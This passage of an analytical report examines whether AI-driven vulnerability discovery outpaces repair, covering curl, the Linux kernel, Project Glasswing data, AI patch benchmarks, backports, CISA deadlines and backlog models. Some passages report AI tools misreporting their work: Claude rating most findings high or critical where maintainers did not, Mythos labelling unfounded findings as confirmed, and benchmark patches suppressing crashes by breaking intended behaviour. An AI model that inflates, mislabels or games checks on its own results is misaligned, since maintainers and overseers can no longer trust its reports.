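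The team also needs a reproducer, a script or program that makes the flaw appear. If the reporter doesn't supply one, a maintainer has to write it, and it later becomes a test for the fix. Somebody then writes the fix and others review it. Somebody also has to work out which versions are affected and write the public advisory. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that curl publishes its advisories with the release that contains the fixes.

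AI has made searching for flaws far cheaper than checking the findings. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which scanning a business application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, not counting the cost of fixes. Contrast sells security products and the 30 minutes is an assumption, but that figure is low by curl's standards.

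### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives the best view of this work across many projects. The table tracks its open-source findings up to 2 November 2026, using data from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
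| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. Six outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the whole process. The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so fewer than 94% would have led to useful work.

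The firms had confirmed over 4,000 more findings than Anthropic had reported to maintainers after review. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were real flaws it had not yet had the capacity to report. Of the reports that maintainers did receive, 63% had no outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. These reports may contain false alarms, which the maintainers then have to identify.

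By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97 of them, or 6%. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. A report can lack a known fix without the maintainer having failed. Many reports were recent, and maintainers had only had days to deal with those that arrived in late October. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the fix and may miss it. Other reports need no security fix because they are mistaken or describe something the project accepts.

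The reports from before 22 May are a fairer test, because by November they were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 fixes were for these reports, only 39% of the reports would have had a known fix. The actual share was probably lower, since some of the fixes must have been for later reports. Counting fixes that Anthropic missed would raise the share, as would removing duplicates from the May total. Still, many of these reports had probably gone well past the customary 90 days without a fix.

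Maintainers seem to fix the most dangerous flaws first. In its May update, Anthropic estimated that 75 of the 530 high or critical severity flaws it had reported were fixed, or 14%. The overall totals for that day imply a rate of about 2% for less serious flaws. The low overall rate therefore overstates how many dangerous flaws remain unfixed. But between May and November, the total number of reported flaws rose by about 3,500, more than six times the increase of 532 in known fixes. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May.

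Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and found that the dashboard then showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Claude also appeared to exaggerate severity in the ledger. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Anthropic hides a finding's CVE number until its disclosure period ends. This may explain some of the other mismatches Garrity noticed, but it doesn't obviously explain the missing fixes. His suspicion that the records hadn't been checked enough was supported in November, when Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent, after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its own earlier findings. The exact figures may therefore be unreliable, but on either of Garrity's counts,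 most reported flaws had no known fix.

### curl: from invented bugs to too many real ones

For years curl paid people who reported security flaws. In 2025 the team began to be overwhelmed by AI-written reports describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened, and curl stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. The reports then improved, a change Stenberg dates to around March in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In his slides, which use data up to September, he describes many good reports and few worthless ones, although new findings tend to be less serious than older ones.

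Version 8.22.0 of curl, released in early September, fixed nine flaws in the tool and its library. The next version fixed 22. By November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 CVEs in curl's whole history up to May.

Three scans with Anthropic's tools show why the curl team can't ignore reports that look minor. In May somebody ran Mythos Preview on curl and sent Stenberg five vulnerabilities that the model had labelled as confirmed. The team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing.

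On 15 September an Anthropic employee used the company's newer scanner to report one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would come on 14 October, 29 days after the report. The flaw could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, but he considered a successful attack unlikely because so many conditions had to be right.

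On 5 November, the scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the weakness it described. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why it classed so few of the reports as vulnerabilities. But 41 of the 45 identified something to fix, and 11 of those problems had yet to be fixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

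curl has tried two ways to protect its maintainers. It refused vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers with support contracts, and several other projects followed its example. The maintainers came back rested and with no known emergency, though Stenberg admitted that it was too early to say whether attackers had benefited.

Since 26 October, curl has required reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, while more serious ones stay private. Each report takes as much work as before, but outsiders can now help to assess it and check the fix. Attackers can read it too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to use a flaw before the fix is released. He wrote that the key maintainers were strained and overloaded, and that the project saw no way to avoid this drawback. More than 90% of curl's reports in recent years were below high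 severity, so the change makes most of the work public.

### The Linux kernel: more fixes, tired reviewers

The Linux kernel has far more developers than curl, and about 40 million lines of code. According to a comment reproduced from LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, reports to the kernel's private security list rose from a few a week to several a day, which forced the team to bring in more maintainers.

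The project has also been producing more fixes. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs per release doubled to about 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2. Kernel CVEs record bug fixes, so these figures count completed repairs. Most of them concern low-priority flaws or obsolete hardware. In July, somebody asked on a security mailing list how organisations were coping with a large batch of these CVEs. Kroah-Hartman replied in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Greg KH, 2026) that the kernel wasn't a special case.

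These repairs need review, and reviewers can be overloaded even when contributors send code that is ready to review rather than just reports of flaws. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the Linux kernel's networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 changes in one development cycle (216 to 324) were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

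Kernel developers have sometimes avoided fixing old code by deleting it. Earlier in the year they removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, a digital telephone technology, which had contained dozens of CVEs. The deleted code no longer needs maintenance, but anyone who still uses the hardware has to replace it or stay on an older kernel.

### Projects with two volunteers

curl has a full-time leader and paying customers, and many companies employ kernel developers. There is much less evidence about small volunteer projects. A Linux Foundation survey described by Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, found that worthless AI-written reports hit large projects hardest, and that burnout was their maintainers' main concern. Small projects may therefore receive fewer bad reports. They also have fewer people to read them.

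Anthropic's 5,087 reports average about seven and a half per project. Suppose a volunteer has four hours a week for a library and needs eight hours to assess each report, which is within curl's range of hours to days. Assessing seven and a half reports would take 60 hours, or 15 weeks. Even with reports from only one company, the volunteer would miss a 90-day deadline before writing any fixes. A full-time maintainer could assess the same reports in less than two weeks.

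This is only an illustration, and some small libraries are simple enough to assess quickly. But larger volunteer communities have the problem too. Google employs well-paid engineers, yet it reported valid bugs in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, without supplying fixes. FFmpeg's maintainers criticised the company for leaving that work to volunteers.

### Can AI write the fixes?

If AI could write fixes as well as it finds flaws, the shortage of maintainers would matter much less. The strongest evidence against relying on AI to write fixes comes from FLAWED, an experiment that the password manager company 1Password published in August 2026 as *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*.

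Its researchers chose six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including the Linux flaw Copy Fail. Each needed changes in several places. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that they wanted flaws less than two months old so that the models wouldn't have seen the fixes during training. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches for every flaw. The researchers varied the models' working environment and instructions, and some instructions were wrong about the cause or the repair. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

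| Result | Share of the remaining 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without harming anything else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes. Correct guidance raised the share only to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. For example, some filtered out certain dangerous characters but kept the unsafe component that made them dangerous, so an attack using different input might still succeed.

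Each attempt at a fix cost between $2 and $3 on average, including automated checks. At a success rate of 26%, that is about $10 per clean fix. This figure excludes the work of identifying the clean patch among roughly four, which is hard to do by reading because a bad patch can look very much like a good one.

The experiment may understate what AI can do. Six difficult flaws can't represent the thousands of simpler ones, and critics told 1Password that the default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. Better models have also been released since. Companies that use AI on their own code, such as Capital One, report much better results. Anthropic reported that one of its models had helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes that speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without waiting for volunteers or coordinating disclosure. Anthropic's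 count doesn't show how many of those patches would have passed 1Password's checks.

In the *PatchBench* (2026) benchmark, 83.1% of AI-written patches stopped the original crash, but the AI agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. Many of the other patches suppressed the crash by changing the program's intended behaviour, for instance by making it print the wrong output. Spending more money on the agents raised the success rate only a little before it levelled off. A project that accepts any patch that stops the crash would therefore accept many bad ones.

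The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to automate the whole process of finding and fixing flaws. Seven finalist teams built systems that found a flaw, proved that it was real, and wrote and tested a patch. All seven published their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half a year later the systems were still largely unusable outside the original teams. They depended on cloud services set up for the competition, which the organisers had since shut down, and the winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 rented machines.

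Chin and colleagues adapted the parts of Atlantis that search for flaws to run on a single computer and tried them on eight open-source projects, with a day and $50 of AI use for each. The system found ten new bugs, including three of high severity. Software tested each AI-written patch by rebuilding the program, trying to reproduce the crash and running the project's own tests, and the researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it. When the researchers wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed one more, but had not replied to the other six reports. Ten bugs are too few for a reliable rate, but even a report with a carefully checked patch may have to wait for somebody to read it.

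In *PatchBench*, the competition's systems also did worse than general-purpose agents running on the same model. Atlantis's patching tools include parts designed around older models, so some of those parts may already be out of date. Maintainers may therefore get more from an ordinary coding agent with thorough tests than from a complicated system that needs its own specialists.

Developers are already using such agents to repair real flaws. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, examined the code changes cited in GitHub's reviewed security advisories. They found 469 advisories with signs that an AI agent had been involved, 431 of them from 2026. The monthly share of advisories with such signs never exceeded 1.1% before December 2025, but was between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September 2026. About half of these advisories concerned flaws rated high or critical,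 a similar proportion to other advisories from the same months, so developers aren't using AI only for trivial cases.

The true share may well be higher, because developers don't always record that an agent helped, and merging changes can erase the record. But a cited change may also be a test or another nearby edit instead of the fix itself. Segal and colleagues didn't measure whether the fixes were good, but they found that advisories with signs of AI involvement got through GitHub's own review no faster than others. That review had slowed for everyone since May as the number of advisories grew. For advisories from projects on GitHub, the typical wait rose from less than half a day in earlier years to about six days.

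### Patches, paid reviewers and money

Stenberg asks reporters to include even an imperfect patch, because one that is 80% right still helps the team understand the problem. In the November scan of curl, a few suggested patches were almost exactly what the team needed, but more often a maintainer had to study an overlong report and write the fix. A patch helps most when the reporter has tested it, understands it and stays available for questions. Otherwise the maintainer has to check the patch as well as the report, a problem the kernel's networking reviewers already have.

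Paid reviewers can remove false alarms and duplicates before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That left maintainers with much less to read, but still an average of more than 16 reports per project. Outside reviewers can show that a bug is real, but they can't make every decision, because maintainers know best which behaviour is intended and how people use the program. The curl team, for example, classed 36 real problems as "just bugs" because it thought they didn't deserve a security warning.

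Funding for this work rose sharply in 2026. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes five industry efforts announced within a few months, including Project Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat and a Linux Foundation programme called Akrites. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to receive reports of flaws and coordinate fixes. Larger projects need help too. The team behind the OpenSSL encryption library told Poireault that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine.

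Some of this support is for companies that use open-source code. Lightwell, for example, focuses on Red Hat's business customers. Volunteers will benefit if such programmes send their fixes to the original projects in a form that is easy to review. If the programmes keep separate repaired versions, paying customers may be safe while everyone else waits for the original project to fix the flaw.

*The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argues for funding the projects themselves. Companies seem unlikely to do this unprompted. Paying customers kept their service during curl's July pause, which gave worried businesses a clear reason to buy a support contract, but no new customers signed up. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep, even as AI coding tools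 give maintainers more to review.

Even generous funding takes time to have an effect. The Linux kernel project could add people to its security team fairly quickly because thousands of developers already work on the code. A library with two volunteers first has to find somebody suitable, and the volunteers then have to spend their few free hours training that person. Paying one of the volunteers to work on the library full-time would increase its capacity to fix flaws much sooner, but only if that volunteer wants to leave another job.

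## Whether fixes reach running systems in time

The second half of premise 4 is that released fixes take too long to reach the systems that need them. Measurements from 2025 support this, even for flaws that criminals were known to be using. Signs also emerged in November 2026 that rushing fixes can take systems down.

### Fixed in the main code, missing from the release

Developers of an open-source project do most of their work on its main branch, the newest copy of the code, but most people run a released version, often an old one. According to *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022), projects usually protect these users by keeping a separate branch for each old version they support, applying security fixes to it and publishing repaired versions at regular intervals. If developers fix a flaw on the main branch but never backport the fix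 (copy it to the older version's branch), people running that version still have the flaw.

Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca Security calls this a backport gap. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he describes looking for security fixes on a project's main branch that were missing from its latest release. The most serious cases were easy to spot because the description of the change often included a GitHub security advisory number. The search is now automated, and he says it has produced thousands of results.

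Nisimi found that the developers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. Backporting is mostly manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have a label that is supposed to trigger the backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails. Small teams tend to put new features first.

In a backport gap, attackers get the clue before users get the fix, rather than on the same day as in an ordinary disclosure. Even users who install every update are exposed, because there is no fix to install. Nisimi's "thousands" are search results, and some may not be usable flaws, either because the release never contained the faulty code or because an attacker can't reach it. He does say that they include serious flaws in popular projects. A search that relies on advisory numbers will also miss fixes whose descriptions don't mention security.

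### Canonical's two-week cycle

Most Linux users get their software from a distribution, a tested collection of programs that one organisation assembles and updates. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu distribution, takes fixes from the kernel developers, adapts them to the versions it supports, tests them and releases them on a schedule. Canonical once used a three-week cycle, but Ubuntu's kernel team found that urgent flaws, customer requests and faulty updates kept interrupting it. By May 2026 Canonical was using a regular four-week cycle, with overlapping two-week cycles for fixes to critical and high-severity flaws.

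In September Canonical announced a single two-week release cycle for fixes of every severity. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes Canonical, which blames the surge in CVEs on AI and on the kernel developers' habit of assigning a CVE number to almost every bug. A fix finished on a random day waits an average of two weeks for release in a four-week cycle and one week in a two-week cycle. Critical and high-severity fixes were already on the two-week cycle, so the change should mainly speed up the rest.

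Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. It did something similar in the spring for Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. According to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026), the kernel team started its next security cycle early, on 3 May. To protect users until the fix was ready, the security team released an update that disabled the faulty part of the kernel, though anyone who needed that part had to do without it.

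### What the catalogue tells the people who install fixes

An organisation with ten thousand computers can't read every advisory. It usually runs a scanner, which lists the software versions on each machine and looks for CVE entries that cover them. Staff sort the matches, often by CVSS score, and work down from the top.

Backports confuse this process. CyberDefenders' *Backporting* gives the example of a 2014 flaw in PHP, a language for building websites. One Linux distribution applied the fix to version 5.3 and kept the version number, so that customers' programs would keep working. A scanner that reads only the version number still reports the flaw, and somebody has to spend time confirming that it was fixed. Missing a real flaw is more dangerous. If nobody has checked whether an old version contains a flaw, the entry may not list that version, in which case its users get no alert.

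Many CVEs also lack a severity score. Fixed Intel cites a Sonatype report in which the number of CVEs doubled in five years while the number without a score rose 37-fold. If both figures are right, the unscored share rose about 18-fold. The figures can't include this year's surge, which more than doubled the annual total by itself. But scoring hasn't collapsed in 2026. About half of this year's entries in Epoch AI's data have a high or critical score, so somebody has scored at least that many.

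Even with complete records, organisations would still have to settle who acts on them. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of people who manage software vulnerabilities. The most persistent problems were a lack of time and expertise, uncertainty about who was responsible, and poorly coordinated processes. Staff also struggled with tools that were hard to understand or to fit into their routines. The studies date from 2010 to 2025, so these problems are older than the AI surge.

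### How long installation takes

The best recent figures come from Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report. They cover flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which organisations had good reason to fix quickly. CyberScoop reports the results for more than 13,000 organisations, and CIS's *Security Stagflation* gives the increase in the number of flaws they faced.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
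|---|---|---|
| Share of listed flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws facing the median organisation | 11 | about 50% more |

A 50% increase takes 11 flaws to about 16. The shares fixed, 38% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, both come to roughly four flaws. This is only a rough guide because it mixes a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many listed flaws as before and left the additional ones unfixed.

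The 43 days probably understate the delay. If only 26% of the flaws were fully fixed, a median for all of them can't be calculated yet, so the figure presumably covers only the fixed ones. But "fully fixed" is a demanding standard. A company that repairs 990 of its 1,000 servers, including all those that face the internet, has removed most of its risk but hasn't fully fixed the flaw.

Much of the data came from Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), Qualys says it contributed more than a billion anonymised records across four editions of the report. Its customers pay for help with patching, so organisations without such help may well patch more slowly. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the data predate the latest AI models, so installation was already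 slowing before the flood of 2026. The flood has probably slowed it further, unless extra staff and automation have made up the difference.

Some systems never get the fix. Orca Security found that 46% of the organisations it studied were still exposed to Log4Shell years after it became public, even though the flaw was well known and the fix was free. Orca sells security software, and it may have counted an organisation as exposed because of a single forgotten copy of log4j.

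### The US directive and its three-day limit

CISA's June 2026 order to federal civilian agencies, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, sets deadlines according to risk. Infosecurity Magazine reports that agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS score. They ask four questions instead, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out:

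- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

There are 16 possible combinations of answers. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) groups them into five deadlines.

| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | On CISA's list and giving total control |
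| 3 days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as an unlisted flaw on an exposed system that allows an automated attack and total control |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws, and some dangerous unlisted ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as a flaw on an internal system that allows an automated attack but only partial control |
| Next major upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four conditions |

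Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting all of these deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules.

The three-day limit is about one-fourteenth of Verizon's median. IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that the three days are calendar days, so a flaw listed on a Friday afternoon must be dealt with by Monday afternoon. The law firm Wiley Rein called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also noted that the three-day limit assumes a fix or other remedy exists.

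The check for intruders adds work to the three days. CISA's guidance gives an agency two hours after a flaw is added to the list to determine whether the strictest deadline applies. Within 24 hours, the agency should collect evidence and then install the fix. Evidence comes first because turning a computer off erases whatever an intruder left in its memory. A report on the agency's findings is due by the end of the third day.

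The strict deadline should apply to few flaws, though. When CISA tried the rules at one large agency, only 1% of the vulnerabilities on its systems needed action within three days, and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The deadlines also change with the circumstances, so an agency that takes a system off the internet may get more time. This gives it a reason to reduce the risk before it can install the fix.

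The rules depend on good information from CISA, which answers three of the four questions for every CVE and leaves each agency to assess only its own exposure. About 570 CVEs a day appeared in November, and Denis Calderone of the firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that CISA had suffered deep cuts to its budget and workforce. CISA's list of exploited flaws is also incomplete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly listed flaws against its decoy systems, and only 12 were on CISA's list. The three-day limit for some unlisted flaws makes up for part of this gap, but only where CISA has correctly judged that an attacker could automate the attack and take full control.

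### Who can install fixes quickly

Some organisations can hire more people to patch flaws. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch those that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. Few organisations could afford this, and contractors who don't know the bank's systems still need its staff to tell them what they can safely restart.

The quickest updates, such as those for browsers and cloud services, need no action from the customer. A browser maker tests one program and can watch for crashes as the update spreads. Users may be safe within days of a fix, even if their employers manage the rest of their computers badly.

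Hospital and industrial equipment is at the other extreme. A hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and may need the manufacturer to confirm that a new version still gives correct readings. A factory may run its control computers continuously between planned shutdowns. If shutdowns come every six months, a fix released on a random day waits three months on average and up to six. A three-day rule would often force these hospitals and factories to interrupt their work.

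Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems that were not designed for today's threats. A supplier may offer the fix only for a newer version, and moving to it can break other programs that relied on the old one. An update that takes ten minutes on a laptop can then take several months. Equipment past the end of support may get no fix at all.

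AI will probably help some of these organisations more than others. It can write test scripts and compare versions, which would suit a bank that runs its own software, but it can't supply the spare scanner a hospital may need while it updates another.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, a series of failures showed how much depends on systems that people are constantly changing. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a worldwide Microsoft outage that interrupted email and other office tools, followed by a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration that grounded flights across the United States for hours. JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had problems. On 17 November the National Security Agency, the largest US spy agency, lost an internal system that its staff use to share classified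 information.

The NSA's outage has the clearest link to patching. Outlook India's *'When You're Big And Powerful, Things Happen'* (2026) reports that US officials attributed it to a software patch, and said that they suspected no cyberattack and that the agency's most important functions kept running. The public evidence is weaker for the other outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues wrote that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, so it is unclear how many involved a security fix. Microsoft said its outage didn't stem from AI.

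Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that senior officials at a hearing in Congress on 18 November attributed the failures as a group to a mixture of new AI capabilities, ageing infrastructure, and more patching and upgrading. The Washington Sun reported a stronger claim, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses found by AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeats this as a reported claim, and McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, notes that it rested on three anonymous sources.

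The administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the FBI's deputy director also told Congress that they had seen no sign of an attack. This doesn't rule out that pressure to patch quickly contributed to some of the failures. If many new flaws are found at once and organisations rush their updates, several may break their own systems in the same week without any technical connection between them.

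But large organisations have outages in ordinary weeks too, and people notice them more when several well-known organisations are named together. One confirmed case and several possible ones don't show that patching has made outages more common. Comparing the number of failures caused by security fixes before and after April 2026 would give much better evidence.

Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton expects more outages and considers upgrades to old systems necessary but inevitably disruptive. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that the government would ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect. With a few days' notice, a bank could put extra staff on duty and postpone other changes. But if the notice includes too much detail about what the patch repairs,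 attackers might also learn where to look.

### How fast is fast enough

How quickly a firm should install a fix depends on the flaw and the machine. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of causing an outage if the firm installs it at once, and a week of testing reduces this to 0.2%. Suppose also that a break-in would cost the firm ten times as much as an outage. Testing is then worth the delay only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. For a remote-access gateway with a flaw that criminals are already using, the chance is very likely higher, and the firm should install the fix immediately. For a flaw on an internal machine that an attacker can reach only with a password, the chance may well be lower.

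CISA's four questions follow much the same logic, and they show why a single deadline for every flaw would be a mistake. A firm that rushes to install a hundred unimportant updates takes a small risk of an outage with each one, gets little protection in return, and leaves its staff less time to test the update that matters.

A staged rollout reduces the damage from a bad update without a long delay. A company with 10,000 computers might update 100 on the first day, 1,000 on the second and the other 8,900 on the third. A fault that appears within a day then affects 100 machines instead of 10,000, and most machines wait only two extra days. Staging works less well for faults that appear only under a full load. A hospital with a single records server cannot stage an update unless it keeps a second copy for tests. Choosing the first 100 machines is also difficult, because unimportant machines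 are the safest to experiment on, but those that face the internet need the fix soonest.

Some caution about new releases is sensible even when they work, because a release can be malicious, as a 2018 version of eslint-scope was. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use third-party libraries within a day of their release. These organisations are the most likely to install a malicious version, because nobody has had time to notice it. Waiting a few days does little harm for routine updates. When a release fixes a flaw already under attack, however, waiting leaves the organisation exposed, so it is better to check that the release is genuine and then install it.

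While an update is being tested, an administrator can protect a system temporarily by turning off the faulty feature, blocking the kind of traffic that an attack needs, or taking the system off the internet. These changes are often quicker to make than an update and easier to undo if they cause trouble. However, somebody has to know enough about the flaw to say what to block, and an attacker may find a way around the protection. Temporary measures also tend to become permanent. A hospital that has blocked an attack has less reason to schedule the real fix soon, and a year later the block may be the system's only protection, even though staff have forgotten why it is there.

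## When reports outrun repairs: backlogs, priorities and the stock of old flaws

A team that keeps up easily in normal months can need years to recover from a short burst of reports, because it can use only its spare capacity to clear the backlog. How much premise 4 matters therefore depends on how large the burst is, how well the team picks out the dangerous flaws, and whether the burst ends.

### Six months of reports, four years of backlog

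Suppose a team can fix 40 flaws a month, normally receives 30 and has no backlog. For six months it receives 120 a month, so its backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 480. When reports drop back to 30 a month, the team can clear only 10 old flaws a month. The backlog then takes 48 months to disappear, eight times as long as the surge lasted.

Small changes in the team's capacity or in the number of reports can greatly change how long the backlog lasts. If the team could fix 50 flaws a month throughout, the backlog would still reach 420, but it would be gone after 21 months. If reports settled at 40 a month instead of 30, the original team would never clear its backlog.

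If the team always fixes the oldest report first, no flaw has to wait 48 months. A flaw that arrives on the last day of the surge has 480 others ahead of it and waits a year. But a year is far too long to leave a dangerous flaw unfixed, so real teams fix urgent flaws first. The flaws that look least important then wait longest, some for nearly all of the 48 months.

### What gets fixed first

If one flaw in ten is urgent, the surge brings 12 urgent flaws a month, and the team can fix 40 of any kind. With perfect sorting, it fixes all 12 straight away and spends its other 28 repairs on ordinary flaws. The backlog still reaches 480, but it contains no urgent flaws. A backlog's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

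If a quarter of the urgent flaws are misclassified, three a month join the backlog of ordinary flaws. After six months, the backlog contains 18 urgent flaws that nobody has identified as urgent, assuming the team ranks them too low to fix any. If the team instead fixed ordinary flaws in order of arrival, it would fix a few of the 18 by chance, leaving about 13 still unidentified.

Marking too many flaws as urgent can be just as harmful. About half of this year's CVEs have a high or critical CVSS score. A team that treated all of these as urgent would have 60 urgent reports a month and time for only 40. A third of the truly dangerous flaws would have to wait, leaving 24 unrepaired after six months, more than the careless sorter left behind. But these would be near the front of the queue, and the team would clear everything marked urgent about five months after reports fell back to normal.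 The flaws that the careless sorter overlooked could wait for years.

### Faghani's model

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, built a mathematical model of the same problem for an organisation with many connected computer systems. Each system has a pool of undiscovered flaws, U, and a backlog of known, unfixed ones, B. Slightly simplified, they change over time like this:

change in U = η − kλU − χ

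change in B = θkλU − (the smaller of B and μ)

Here η is the rate at which programmers and administrators introduce new flaws, and χ is the rate at which flaws vanish before anyone finds them, for example because somebody deletes old code. People normally find a share λ of the pool in each period, and AI multiplies that share by k. Only a fraction θ of the flaws found need any work, and μ is the capacity to repair them.

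The backlog stays under control if, over the long run, flaws that need work arrive more slowly than the organisation can fix them. Over a short period, this condition gives the largest speed-up in discovery, k, that a team can absorb. The team in the example has a capacity of 40 and normally receives 30 reports, so it can absorb k = 40/30, or a third more discovery, but would fall behind if discovery doubled.

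Faghani also assumes that sorting gets worse under pressure. If L is the number of incoming flaws divided by the number that staff can assess, the quality of sorting is 1 as long as L is at most 1, and beyond that it is

Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

where γ sets how badly overload affects the staff. With γ = 1 and three times as many flaws as people can assess, Q falls to a third. The model divides an organisation's exposure by Q, so exposure triples even before the longer backlog is taken into account. Faghani chose this formula for its simplicity and reports that other formulas behaved similarly in preliminary checks.

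The exposure window for a single flaw is the repair time minus the time attackers need to build a reliable exploit, or zero if the repair comes first. If a repair takes 60 days and an exploit takes 50, the window is 10 days. If AI lets attackers work five times as fast, they need 10 days and the window grows to 50, even though defenders are no slower.

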